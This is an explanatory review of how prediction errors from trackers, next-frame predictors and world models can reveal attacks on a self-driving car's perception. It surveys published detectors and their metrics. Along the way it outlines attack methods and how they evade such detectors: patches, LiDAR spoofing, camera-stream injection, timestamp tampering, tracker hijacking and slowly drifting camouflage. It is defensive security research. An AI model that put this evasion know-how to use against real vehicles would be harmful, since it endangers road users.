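# Next-frame and trajectory prediction errors as a signal that a vehicle's perception is under attack

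## Why would an attack on perception show up as a prediction error?

A self-driving car perceives the road through cameras, radar and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Someone who interferes with those sensors, or with the objects in front of them, can make the car brake for a nonexistent obstacle or drive towards a real one. Some defences rely on traffic being fairly predictable over short intervals. For example, a truck that was 20 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago is still roughly 20 metres ahead. A model that has learned such regularities can predict the next observation, and software can measure the difference between that prediction and what the system then observes. This difference is the prediction error, which control engineers also call the residual or the innovation. A large error may mean that somebody is attacking the car's perception.

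Several kinds of model can supply the prediction. A next-frame predictor outputs the next camera image from past images and sometimes the vehicle's actions. A world model learns how a whole scene evolves given past observations and actions, and usually predicts in a compressed internal space, called a latent space, instead of in pixels. A motion forecaster predicts the future positions of individual road users from their past positions, without using the image.

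### From the sensor to the brake

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes the vehicles' standard design module by module. Sensor data first reaches an object detector, which draws a box around each car, pedestrian or sign and labels its class. A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into tracks. A track is the sequence of positions or boxes that the system assigns to one object over time. A forecaster extends the tracks into the future, a planner chooses a path that avoids them, and controllers turn the path into steering and braking.

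The tracking stage matters most here because it already makes predictions. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) describe the common arrangement, in which each track has its own Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the object's position and velocity, projects the estimate forward to the next frame, and then corrects it towards whatever box the detector outputs. To keep out brief mistakes, the tracker opens a new track only after an object has been detected in several frames, and deletes an old one only after a longer run of misses. At 30 frames per second, the thresholds Jia and colleagues use are 6 frames and 60 frames.

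Some newer systems do not divide the work this way. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that end-to-end systems learn to drive directly from sensor data and vision-language-action models combine perception, reasoning and control in one network, but both still need perception that stays consistent over time. *AD²* (2026) applies the same idea to end-to-end driving, using a classifier that looks for inconsistencies between successive images and between cameras with overlapping views.

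An attacker can enter this chain at several points. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the camera pipeline alone, distinguishes eight classes of attack. In some, the attacker never touches the car but prints a pattern on a sticker, shows it on a screen or projects it onto a surface to make the object detector err. Others aim energy at the sensor. A laser can blind a camera, and flickering light can produce stripes in an image because many cameras read out their pixels line by line. Against LiDAR, an attacker can fire laser pulses timed to resemble real reflections, which adds false objects to the scan or hides real ones.

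An attacker can also tamper with the data link. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) presents a tool that accesses the camera's video stream through the car's internal Ethernet. The tool can halt the camera, send prepared images of a stop sign and restart the camera, or it can insert a few forged rows of pixels into an otherwise genuine frame. An attacker may not need false content. *STA* (2026) describes how systems with several sensors pair messages whose timestamps lie within a set tolerance, so an attacker who delays messages or alters timestamps can cause the system to combine views of two different moments.

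### The detector in three steps

The observation at time t, x_t, may be an image, a latent state or the position of a bounding box.

1. It predicts the observation from the past: x̂_t = f(x_{t−m}, …, x_{t−1}), where m is the number of past observations that the model uses. Some models also take the vehicle's recent actions as input.
2. It computes an anomaly score from the prediction error: s_t = d(x_t, x̂_t), where d is some measure of distance.
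3. It raises an alarm when s_t exceeds a threshold θ.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) uses this scheme, with a network that predicts the next frame of a video game from the last m frames and actions. The scheme is older than neural networks. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) presents it as ordinary fault detection. An estimator forecasts how the system would evolve without faults, and a statistical test checks whether the residuals still follow their usual distribution. Such a test can combine evidence from many moments instead of judging each alone. One of Peri and Wool's detectors is cruder. It compares the colour histograms of consecutive frames, in effect predicting that the next frame will have the same colours as the last.

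Whether an attack shows up as a prediction error depends largely on the predicted quantity, x. A sticker on the back of a van can make the van's bounding box jump sideways or vanish while hardly altering the image as a whole. An error score averaged over all pixels may barely change, but a detector that compares boxes would register the jump. A forecaster that works only with boxes cannot detect a corrupted region of the image that produces no false box.

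Four numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of attacked cases that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of unattacked cases that raise one, and it is hard to interpret unless we know whether the cases are frames, objects or whole episodes. Precision is the share of alarms that an attack caused. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random attacked case scores higher than a random normal one, and guessing would give 50%. Suppose a detector scores four attacked driving clips at 9, 7, 6 and 2, and ten unattacked ones at 8, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

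| Threshold | Detection rate, per attacked clip | False alarm rate, per unattacked clip | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 4.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 1.5 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

AUROC does not depend on the threshold. These clips form 40 pairs of one attacked and one unattacked clip, and the attacked clip scores higher in 32 of them, so the AUROC is 80%. Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one clip in a thousand were under attack, the middle threshold would produce 75 true alarms and 19,980 false ones in every 100,000 clips, a precision below 0.4%.

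### When the error appears

An attack produces a prediction error only if it contradicts a prediction, so its timing matters as much as its method.

A false object that suddenly appears where the model predicted empty road causes a prediction error immediately. The error is easier to see when the object is larger. When Peri and Wool replaced a whole frame with a picture of a stop sign, their histogram detector separated real from fake perfectly on their own recordings across a range of thresholds. When they inserted only the sign, on videos from the public BDD100K driving dataset, the same detector did no better than guessing. A motion forecaster has a different problem, because it has no past positions for an object that has just appeared. Detectors of LiDAR ghost objects therefore have to check whether earlier frames gave any reason to expect the object, or wait to see how it moves.

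When an object suddenly disappears from perception, the system still predicts it but no longer observes it. If the detector counts the missing observation as an error, as it must to catch this attack, the error lasts until the tracker deletes the object's track, up to two seconds with the settings above. An attacker cannot easily shorten this period. Jia and colleagues calculate that an attack that only hides an object must succeed in at least 98% of frames to remove it from the tracker's output. After the track is deleted, there is no prediction to compare with observations, so the error ends even though the real object is still there.

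An attack that changes an object's class label can cause a brief error or a lasting one. In one test case from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), the car correctly recognises a stop sign for three frames and begins to slow down, then the attacker changes the label to a speed limit sign. Comparing successive labels reveals an error only when the label changes, and comparing positions reveals none because the sign stays where it was. For moving objects, the label can also be checked against the motion. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues trained a network called PercepGuard to infer an object's class from its track alone. It raises an alarm whenever the inferred class differs from the object detector's label. A car labelled "person" still moves like a car, so this mismatch can last as long as the attack. PercepGuard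 needs about five frames. On BDD100K it caught more than 99% of attacks that did not try to evade it, at a false alarm rate of 5% per object, but only 86% when the attacker used a large patch and optimised it to fool both PercepGuard and the object detector.

Attacks that shift an object's position range from abrupt to almost imperceptible. In an abrupt attack, the attacker moves the box of the car in front into the next lane from one frame to the next, which produces a clear prediction error at onset. The tracker hijacking attack of Jia and colleagues instead searches for the largest displacement that the tracker will still accept as the same object, so in effect the tracker's tolerance for prediction error sets the size of the jump. That displacement gives the track a false velocity. Attacking three frames was enough in nearly every trial, while attacks that ignored the tracker succeeded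 at most 25% of the time.

Ju and colleagues design a more gradual attack. They put a fixed camouflage on a vehicle, and its appearance changes as the victim drives past, so that the detected box drifts a little more with each frame. Their optimisation penalises any step that departs from a constant size, and the result resembles a car easing into the lane. On scenes from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, up to 87.5% of the attacks ended in hard braking. Such an attack should produce a small prediction error throughout and never a large one. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a related attack that perturbs boxes only slightly, and PercepGuard raised an alarm in only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. PercepGuard looks for wrong labels, so this was hardly a fair test of prediction errors in general, but it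 does show how little a subtle shift disturbs a track.

Finally, the patch may already be on the sign or the car when it first comes into view. The model then has no earlier frames of the object without the patch to extrapolate from, so in principle no error appears. In practice, the patch's effect tends to come and go, because the viewing angle and distance change while the printed pattern stays the same. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that in one simulated approach to an altered stop sign, the average confidence of a group of object detectors rose and fell over the whole distance. A predictor that compares confidences or boxes could detect those changes, though attackers may be able to remove some of them.

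### Why the error fades

Many attacks make the prediction error spike at onset and then drop to almost nothing, although the attack continues. The error drops because the predictor works from past observations, which include false data once the attack has begun.

A Kalman filter makes this easy to calculate. Zhang, Zhou and Tokekar (2018), in *Strategies to Inject Spoofed Measurement Data to Mislead Kalman Filter*, derive how far a series of false measurements pulls the filter's estimate away from where it would otherwise be. In the simplest version of their formula, the filter tracks position along one line and moves its estimate a fixed fraction K of the way towards each new measurement. If the attacker adds the same offset ε to every measurement, then after t false measurements the estimate has moved by

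ε · (1 − (1 − K)^t),

and the part of the next prediction error that comes from the attack is whatever remains, ε · (1 − K)^t. With the noise levels from their simulations, K settles at about 0.62. A false jump of 3 metres then adds 3 metres to the prediction error at onset, 1.15 metres one step later, 0.44 after that and 0.17 at the fourth measurement. By then the filter has adopted the false position almost completely and predicts it well. Trackers that also estimate velocity respond less smoothly, since the jump first looks like fast motion and the error can overshoot in the other direction, but the error from a constant offset still dies away.

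For a next-frame predictor with a memory of m frames, the turnover is complete after m attacked frames. Peri and Wool's detectors have a memory of one frame and show the effect in its purest form. During an attack that displayed the same fake stop sign for dozens of frames, the histogram and optical-flow detectors raised alarms at the start and the end and were quiet in between. The second alarm came when the genuine video returned, because by then the genuine scene was the surprise. (One of their other detectors did stay on throughout. It works the opposite way, raising an alarm when consecutive frames are too similar, and so catches a frozen picture that a prediction error would pass as perfect.)

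Because of fading, a published detection rate can also depend on whether it is calculated per attack or per frame. A detector that catches the first frame of a 50-frame attack and misses the other 49 has a detection rate of 100% per attack and 2% per frame.

Some attacks keep causing prediction errors for as long as they last. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) studied cars that share LiDAR data, some of which send corrupted features to the rest. The similarity between successive perception outputs was around 0.8 in normal driving and well below 0.3 under three standard attack algorithms. These attacks seem to scramble the output differently in each frame, so earlier frames do not help to predict the next one. The error fades when the false scene is consistent from frame to frame, which an attacker also needs to get past the tracker.

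### Three causes of a large error

An attack is only one explanation for a large prediction error. Real but unexpected events also produce one, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van or a driver braking hard for no visible reason. In these cases, the observation is correct. The remaining possibility is that the model predicted badly even though nothing unusual happened. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) reports that, in video games and simulated control tasks, anomaly scores can be high in the first few steps of a normal episode because the world model starts from an arbitrary internal state and has not yet received enough observations to predict well.

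The score s_t does not show which of these produced it. An alarm rejects only the hypothesis that the observation was normal for this model. Zhang, Luo and colleagues make a similar point in their survey, where they say that consistency checks in general can serve as a defence only where the errors caused by attacks can be separated from harmless variation. A better predictor reduces the errors that come from bad predictions, but it cannot foresee a pedestrian whom no sensor has yet detected. Some ways of confusing the causes are also more harmful than others, because a car that treats a surprising observation as an attack and discards it may be ignoring a real pedestrian.

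## How can a predicted camera image reveal an attacked one?

The idea of checking video against a forecast comes from surveillance, where researchers wanted software to detect unusual events in footage from fixed cameras. They often used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They trained it only on normal footage, hoping it would rebuild abnormal scenes badly. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection*, objected that a network with enough capacity may rebuild abnormal scenes just as well as normal ones. Their network instead predicts each frame from only the four frames before it.

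An autoencoder can copy an attacker's false stop sign from its input to its output, which leaves no error, but a next-frame predictor cannot copy a sign that first appears in the frame it is predicting.

### Training and scoring a next-frame predictor

Liu and colleagues train their predictor to minimise a weighted sum of four losses:

- The intensity loss is the squared difference between predicted and real pixel values.
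- The gradient loss compares the differences between neighbouring pixels, which sharpens edges in the predicted image.
- The optical-flow loss concerns movement. Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel from one frame to the next. A separate network estimates the flow from the last known frame to the predicted frame, and from the last known frame to the real one. The loss is the difference between those estimates.
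- The adversarial loss comes from another network that learns to tell predicted frames from real ones. It falls when the predictor's output passes for real.

The intensity loss accounts for most of the detection performance. On Avenue, a public surveillance dataset, the per-frame AUROC was 82.0% with the intensity loss alone and 84.9% with all four losses.

To score a frame, they use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely one image matches another:

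PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE).

MAX is the largest possible pixel value. MSE is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted and real pixel values, averaged over all pixels. PSNR is in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means a smaller prediction error, and each increase of 10 dB means the MSE is ten times smaller.

They then rescale the PSNR within each test video, so that the best-predicted frame scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A car could not do this while driving, because the highest and lowest PSNR are only available once the drive ends. The rescaling also gives a frame a score of 0 in every video, even if nothing unusual happened. So the published AUROCs do not show how well a fixed threshold would work on the road.

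Across four surveillance datasets, the AUROC per frame ranged from 72.8% on ShanghaiTech, which covers 13 scenes, to 95.4% on a dataset from a pedestrian area where every anomaly was a vehicle, such as a bicycle or a car. An earlier autoencoder scored 60.9% and 85.0% on the same two datasets. These were strong results for 2017, and later systems improved on them. *A Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection Framework via Memory-Augmented Flow Reconstruction* (2021) presents HF²-VAD, which combines frame prediction with an autoencoder for optical flow and reached 91.1% on Avenue.

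The duration of the error is also informative. In a small staged dataset, Liu and colleagues observed that PSNR dips briefly when a pedestrian stands at a crossroads and recovers once the pedestrian has picked a direction, while a truck that drives into the scene keeps PSNR low. They conclude that ordinary uncertainty does little harm to the method. But an attack can also cause only a brief dip. The error from a false sign that stays in place may fade after four frames, so a rule that ignores brief dips would miss the sign.

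Predicting further ahead gives an anomaly more time to depart from the forecast. Baradaran and Bergevin (2023), in *Future Video Prediction from a Single Frame for Video Anomaly Detection*, trained a network to predict ten frames from the previous ten. On ShanghaiTech, the AUROC rose from 74.4% for the first predicted frame to 78.9% for the tenth. However, the network could also detect an abnormal movement in the past frames and continue it correctly, which kept the error small however far ahead it predicted. For example, a car moving at a constant high speed through a pedestrian area is abnormal but easy to extrapolate. They therefore switched to predicting from a single frame and its initial motion, so that the network receives less information about the abnormal movement.

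### Comparing actions instead of pixels

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* deals with deliberate attacks that a person could not see, unlike large, visible anomalies such as bicycles and trucks. The attacks target a policy, a neural network that plays a video game by assigning a probability to each available action. The attacker knows the policy's parameters and slightly alters the image so that the policy gives a different action the highest probability.

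The detector runs the policy on both the observed frame x_t and the frame x̂_t predicted from past frames and actions. The anomaly score is the L1 distance between the resulting action probabilities, the sum of their absolute differences:

s_t = Σ_a |π(a | x_t) − π(a | x̂_t)|,

where π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives to action a when its input is x. Suppose the policy would move up with probability 0.8 on the predicted frame, and down or not at all with probability 0.1 each. On the observed frame, up has 0.1 and down has 0.8. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.4, out of a possible 2, although the images may look identical.

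The researchers tested this on five Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. For each game, they trained the predictor on a million frames of attack-free play that included some random moves. They used three algorithms to create the attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes all pixels in one step, the basic iterative method takes many smaller steps, and Carlini and Wagner's method treats the search for a perturbation as an optimisation problem. No attack could change a pixel by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each time step had a 50% chance of being attacked.

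Only attacks that changed the player's action counted as attacks to detect. This seems sensible, since a perturbation that leaves the action unchanged does no immediate harm, but it also favors a detector that looks for changed actions.

The paper tests the prediction-based detector against three detectors that work from a single frame. The first, feature squeezing, smooths the image with a filter. The second is an autoencoder with the predictor's architecture but without the action input. The third uses dropout, which randomly disables parts of the policy network, and measures how much the output varies over 30 runs. The prediction-based detector compared favourably with all three in every game. The paper reports these results as curves of precision against detection rate, so it gives no false alarm rate per frame that could be applied to driving.

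The score also stayed high during attacks lasting 200 consecutive frames, even though the predictor's memory must have filled with attacked frames almost immediately. This happened because the attacker designed the perturbation to mislead the policy, and it has little effect on the predictor, which still produces a roughly clean image. The predictor's resistance to the perturbation would not help against a plainly visible false stop sign, which the predictor would soon include in its own predictions.

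After an alarm, the player can choose its action from the predicted frame instead of the observed one. It then kept scoring well even when most frames were under attack, whereas choosing random actions after an alarm did not work nearly as well. The method depends on accurate predictions. The researchers saved the Pong predictor at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations, and the more accurate versions detected attacks better. They expect the method to suit games, simulators and controlled settings such as indoor robotics. Public roads are an unconstrained physical setting, and the researchers call extending the method to such settings "not trivial" because appearances vary so much and the immediate future is uncertain. They also assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector.

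### Why small changes disappear in the average

A simple calculation shows why it helps to compare actions. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that MAX is 1. If the attacker changes no pixel by more than 0.003, the MSE between the attacked and the clean image is at most 0.003² = 0.000009, which is a PSNR of about 50.5 dB or higher. Now take a next-frame predictor that reaches 30 dB on clean images. Its ordinary MSE is 0.001, about 110 times as large. A detector that measured the error in pixels would have to notice a change of less than 1% in a quantity that varies much more than that by itself. (This assumes that the perturbation is unrelated to the predictor's mistakes. Even if it matched them perfectly, it could raise the total by only about a fifth.)

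The policy reacts so strongly because the attacker chooses whether to brighten or darken each pixel so that thousands of tiny effects add up inside the network. Squaring the differences discards the direction of each change, even though the attack depends on it. A change of 0.003 is less than one grey level in an 8-bit image, so these attacks alter the network's numerical input, not the scene in front of the camera.

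Physical attacks usually make large changes in a small area. Suppose a patch covers 1% of the image and changes the pixels there by a mean square of 0.1, roughly the difference between dark grey and mid-grey. Averaged over the whole frame, it adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the MSE. That equals the predictor's ordinary error, so the MSE doubles and PSNR falls from 30 to 27 dB. This would be noticeable if the ordinary error were constant, but not if it often doubles without an attack.

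Within the patch, the error rises from 0.001 to 0.101, a factor of about 100. This is why it helps to divide the image into regions and score each one separately. However, scoring more regions creates more chances for a false alarm. An image of 512 × 256 pixels contains 128 squares of 32 × 32 pixels, and if the detector uses only the square with the highest error, a single badly predicted tree can trigger it.

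The other option is to measure the error in outputs that matter for driving. By analogy with the Atari detector, a car could run its object detector or its driving network on both the predicted and the observed image and compare the results. This would reveal perturbations that barely change the pixels but have large effects, though it would also pick up any flaw in the predicted image that confuses the object detector. A system can also compare compressed representations, and *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) discusses how a world model could supply them.

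### What changes when the camera moves

*Survey on video anomaly detection in dynamic scenes with moving cameras* (Jiao, Wan and colleagues, 2023) points out that both the background and the objects in front of it change constantly when the camera is on a car, whereas a surveillance camera records the same background all day. Earlier surveys of the field concentrated on static cameras.

The car's own motion (ego-motion) shifts almost every pixel, and nearby objects move across the image faster than distant ones. To predict the next frame, a network has to estimate the car's speed and rotation and the distance to everything in view. If these estimates are slightly wrong, every edge in the predicted image is a little out of place. Where a white wall meets a dark window, an offset of one pixel produces a very large squared error.

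Some of the next image is also absent from the previous ones. Hirose, Kotoyori and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time Video Prediction With Fast Video Interpolation Model and Prediction Training*, explain how many predictors build a frame by moving existing pixels:

Î_{t+1} = M · W(I_t) + (1 − M) · W(I_{t−1}).

W shifts each of the last two images along the estimated optical flow, and M sets how much each shifted image contributes at every pixel. When the car passes a parked van, the wall behind the van comes into view. Neither earlier image contains those pixels, so the network has to generate them. An adversarial patch that is already in both images moves with the rest of the scene.

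Blur and lighting changes can also raise the prediction error when there is no attack. When several futures are possible, a network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict their average, which is blurred. Bumps and sharp turns can blur the real image too. Lighting can change across the whole image at once, for example when the car leaves a tunnel or the camera adjusts its exposure. If every pixel becomes brighter by just 0.03, the MSE rises by about 0.0009, nearly as much as the adversarial patch above raises it.

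Published results on driving footage show how large the ordinary prediction error is. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) tested two next-frame predictors on Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes: an autoencoder trained to predict, and PredNet, an established video prediction network. *HMPDM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generated several future frames with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step, and tested it on Cityscapes and KITTI, another driving dataset. The table converts each PSNR into an approximate MSE and adds the same 1% patch.

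| Predictor and footage | Frames predicted | PSNR without attack | MSE, on a 0 to 1 scale | Fall in PSNR caused by the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1 | 30.0 dB | 0.0010 | 3.0 dB |
| Bolte and colleagues, autoencoder, Cityscapes | 1 | 25.5 dB | 0.0028 | 1.3 dB |
| Bolte and colleagues, PredNet, Cityscapes | 1 | 23.4 dB | 0.0046 | 0.9 dB |
| Li and colleagues, Cityscapes | 28 | 21.4 dB | 0.0073 | 0.6 dB |
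| Li and colleagues, KITTI | 5 | 18.6 dB | 0.0137 | 0.3 dB |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the image sizes and the number of predicted frames differ. The diffusion model's figures also overstate its typical accuracy, since the evaluation generates ten possible futures and keeps the best result. On the full Cityscapes test, that model scored best for how realistic its videos are, but not for how closely each frame matches the real one. A detector needs a close match, because a realistic prediction with the cars in the wrong places would still set off the alarm.

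Real driving footage can be hard to predict, even for a model that does well on computer-generated video. In *Flow and Depth Assisted Video Prediction with Latent Transformer* (2025), one design reached 25.9 dB on computer-generated clips of an object passing behind another, but only 15.3 dB on the KITTI driving dataset.

Prediction one frame ahead has improved considerably. Hirose and colleagues measure it with MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of images at several scales and equals 1 for identical images. On Cityscapes, PredNet scores 0.840 and their best model scores 0.977, but the best model falls to 0.871 when predicting five frames ahead. The surveillance result that favours longer predictions may therefore not hold for driving, where ordinary prediction error grows quickly as the model predicts further ahead.

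Bolte and colleagues tried to reduce the ordinary error, which was much higher in finely textured regions. They blurred both the predicted and the real image before subtracting them, which brought the MSE close to zero in many ordinary situations. They also used a segmentation network, which assigns a class to each pixel, and kept the error only for people, vehicles and other mobile objects. They gave more weight to errors near the bottom of the image, where objects are usually closer. On a demonstration video, the highest score came from a pedestrian suddenly crossing at a bend. They had no labelled data, so they could not calculate a detection rate.

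These steps were meant to find unusual situations rather than attacks, and each one makes some attacks harder to detect. Blurring would remove much of a fine-grained perturbation. Traffic signs and traffic lights are not mobile objects, so the error on an altered stop sign would be set to zero. The segmentation network takes the same image as input as the rest of the system, so if an attack makes a pedestrian vanish from its output, the score leaves out the prediction error on that pedestrian.

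Another remedy is to give the predictor the car's steering commands, so that it does not have to guess where the camera is going. *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (Patel, Saridena and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that uses a network to predict the next image from the previous four, once for each of 15 possible steering commands. The detector finds the prediction that best matches the real image and compares that prediction's steering command with the one the controller issued. A large difference means that the camera's view is not moving as the issued command implies.

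They tested this method on a small indoor vehicle by having a person override the steering until the vehicle hit a wall. The plots show a clear deviation, but the paper gives no detection or false alarm rates. The camera images were also genuine throughout. The method ought to catch an attacker who replays footage in which the car turns differently. It seems much less likely to catch a patch on a sign, because the rest of the image would still match the correct steering command.

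### Monitors that use several frames without predicting any

Many monitors for self-driving cars look at a series of images but do not forecast the next one. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated driving that rebuilds the current image with an autoencoder. The "prediction" in the title refers to the car's misbehaviour. SelfOracle averages the last k reconstruction errors and compares the average with a threshold, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. If an attack caused an error in only one frame, the averaging would divide that error by k.

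*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) includes an attack in which lines painted on a simulated road steer a car off course, causing a crash in 69 of 105 episodes. The paper's monitor checks whether the images resemble the training data and does not predict future frames. Frame prediction might have had trouble detecting this attack, since painted lines stay on the road and move through the image as real markings do.

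Recent detectors have mostly used other methods. The *AD²* classifier compares two successive sets of camera images and labels the newer set as normal or as one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or faint ghost objects added digitally. In the CARLA driving simulator, it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but it had trained on the same three attacks, and the test did not include attackers who knew about the classifier. Some samples in the dataset have an attack in both sets of images, so the classifier must be able to recognise the corruption without a sudden change between them. Two methods that had not learned the attacks' characteristics detected the blur perfectly but did no better than guessing on the ghost objects.

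*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares different outputs for the same image. One network draws boxes around objects and another outlines them pixel by pixel, and a disagreement suggests an attack. Requiring the same output over several frames is a weaker check. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested adversarial patches on three driving systems that use vision-language models. The errors lasted 6 to 8 consecutive frames on average, so a rule that waits for 3 to 5 frames to agree would accept the false output.

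### Frame prediction tested in driving

*Hybrid Video Anomaly Detection for Anomalous Scenarios in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Imhof and colleagues, 2024) is the most complete test of frame prediction from a moving car. It adapts HF²-VAD, the surveillance system that scored 91.1% on Avenue, and trains it on more than 30,000 frames of normal driving in CARLA. To limit the effect of the moving background, the system uses an object detector to cut out each vehicle, then shrinks the cutout to 32 × 32 pixels. One network reconstructs the vehicle's optical flow, and another predicts the vehicle's next image. The predictor also uses the optical flow between the current image and the next one, so its prediction is not based on the past alone.

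The system combines the two errors, each standardised with its mean μ and standard deviation σ on normal training data:

S = w_r · (S_r − μ_r) / σ_r + w_p · (S_p − μ_p) / σ_p.

S_r is the error in the rebuilt flow, S_p is the prediction error, and w_r and w_p are their weights. The researchers tried several weights on 13 scenarios in which the car ahead brakes suddenly. Given the correct vehicle boxes, the AUROC per frame was 69.2% for the predicted images alone and 79.1% for the optical flow alone. Combining them gave no improvement. The original surveillance system weighted the predicted images ten times more than the flow, and those weights gave 76.2% here.

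The difference was even larger per pixel. At a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels, the predicted images alone falsely flagged 97% of normal pixels, compared with 3% for the flow. In this test, adding the predicted image to a check on current motion brought no measurable improvement.

Object detection errors reduced the combined system's AUROC further, from 79.1% to 67.0%, when the boxes came from a real object detector instead of the simulator. In heavy rain, the detector sometimes missed the vehicle ahead, so the system had nothing to score. An attack that hides a vehicle from the detector would have the same effect. The system also often gave high scores to cars that were just turning, perhaps because it had mostly seen cars driving straight ahead.

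These scenarios contain real braking and no attacks. The other two projects that predict images from a moving vehicle, by Bolte and colleagues and by Patel and colleagues, also involved no tampering with the camera. The direct evidence that a predicted image can expose an attacked one therefore still comes from Atari games, where the predictor was accurate and the detector compared actions instead of pixels.

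## Do world models give a better signal than predicted pixels?

A next-frame predictor has to predict every leaf and brick accurately, although few of them matter for driving. A world model avoids some of this work by predicting a latent state, a short list of numbers, instead of an image. If the latent state keeps information about the car ahead and drops the texture of the road, the prediction error without an attack should shrink, and an attack should be easier to detect.

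Researchers have tested this idea mainly on video games, simulated robots and a few real machines, where the detectors had to find faults, unfamiliar conditions or altered physics. Nobody tried to deceive the detectors, and an attacker can choose changes that a broken motor would never produce, so the results only show how well each score picks up change in general.

### How a world model measures surprise

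*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* takes its anomaly score from DreamerV2, one of a family of world models that learn together with a policy for a game or a robot. The calculation has four steps:

1. A recurrent network updates its memory, h_t, from the previous memory, the previous latent state and the last action.
2. From this memory alone, the model predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state, z_t. This is the prior, p(z_t | h_t).
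3. The new image x_t arrives, and the model calculates a second distribution from the memory and the image together. This is the posterior, q(z_t | h_t, x_t).
4. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, summed over the possible latent states:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_z q(z) · ln(q(z) / p(z)).

The result is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the image adds no information to the prediction, the two distributions are the same and the score is zero. Training already reduces this divergence on normal data, so a system that runs such a model can get the score with little extra computation.

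Suppose the latent state is a single number, and both distributions are bell curves (Gaussians) with the same standard deviation σ, centred on μ_q and μ_p. The divergence is then

KL(q ‖ p) = (μ_q − μ_p)² / (2σ²).

An error of 2 units gives 4/2 = 2 nats when σ is 1 and 4/8 = 0.5 nats when σ is 2, so doubling the model's uncertainty cuts the contribution of the same error to a quarter.

The posterior is usually narrower than the prior, because the image removes some of the uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 1 for the posterior and 2 for the prior, the score is about 0.32 nats even if the prediction is centred on the right value. So some surprise is normal wherever several futures are possible, such as at a junction.

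*Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* explains that DreamerV2 and its successor DreamerV3 use categories instead of bell curves. The same principle applies. If the image leaves no doubt about the category, the score is −ln of that category's prior probability. A prior probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69 nats, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

Taking uncertainty into account should prevent some false alarms. On an empty motorway, the model can predict the position of the car ahead with little uncertainty, so a small displacement from that position scores high. At a busy junction, where predictions are less certain, the same displacement scores low, as do many harmless turns and hesitations. An attacker can therefore wait for a junction, where a small displacement is less likely to raise an alarm.

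Compression can also hide an attack. The overview shows a street scene reconstructed by MILE, a driving world model, in which the cyclist from the original image is missing. The latent state may have lacked the cyclist, or the decoder, which turns latent states back into images, may have failed to reproduce it. If the latent state lacked the cyclist, an attack that erased the cyclist from the camera image would cause no latent surprise. As with other predictors, the score can also fade once false data has entered the model's memory.

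### Latent surprise compared with pixel differences

The novelty detection paper makes the most direct comparison. It trains DreamerV2 on normal versions of games and simulated robot tasks, then changes something, such as making the cars in Freeway invisible or a robot's joints harder to move. The pixel-based alternative decodes both the prior and the posterior into images and averages the absolute difference between them.

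The KL score had the higher AUROC in 36 of the 41 changed environments. In three others both scores reached at least 99%, and the pixel score was higher in the remaining two. Some of the gaps were large, as when the researchers disabled the enemies in Seaquest and the KL score reached 96.2% while the pixel score reached 67.8%. They suggest that pixel differences are a poor measure of how much the meaning of a scene has changed. However, the pixel score compared two images from the decoder, so these results do not show how well comparing a predicted frame directly with the camera image would have worked.

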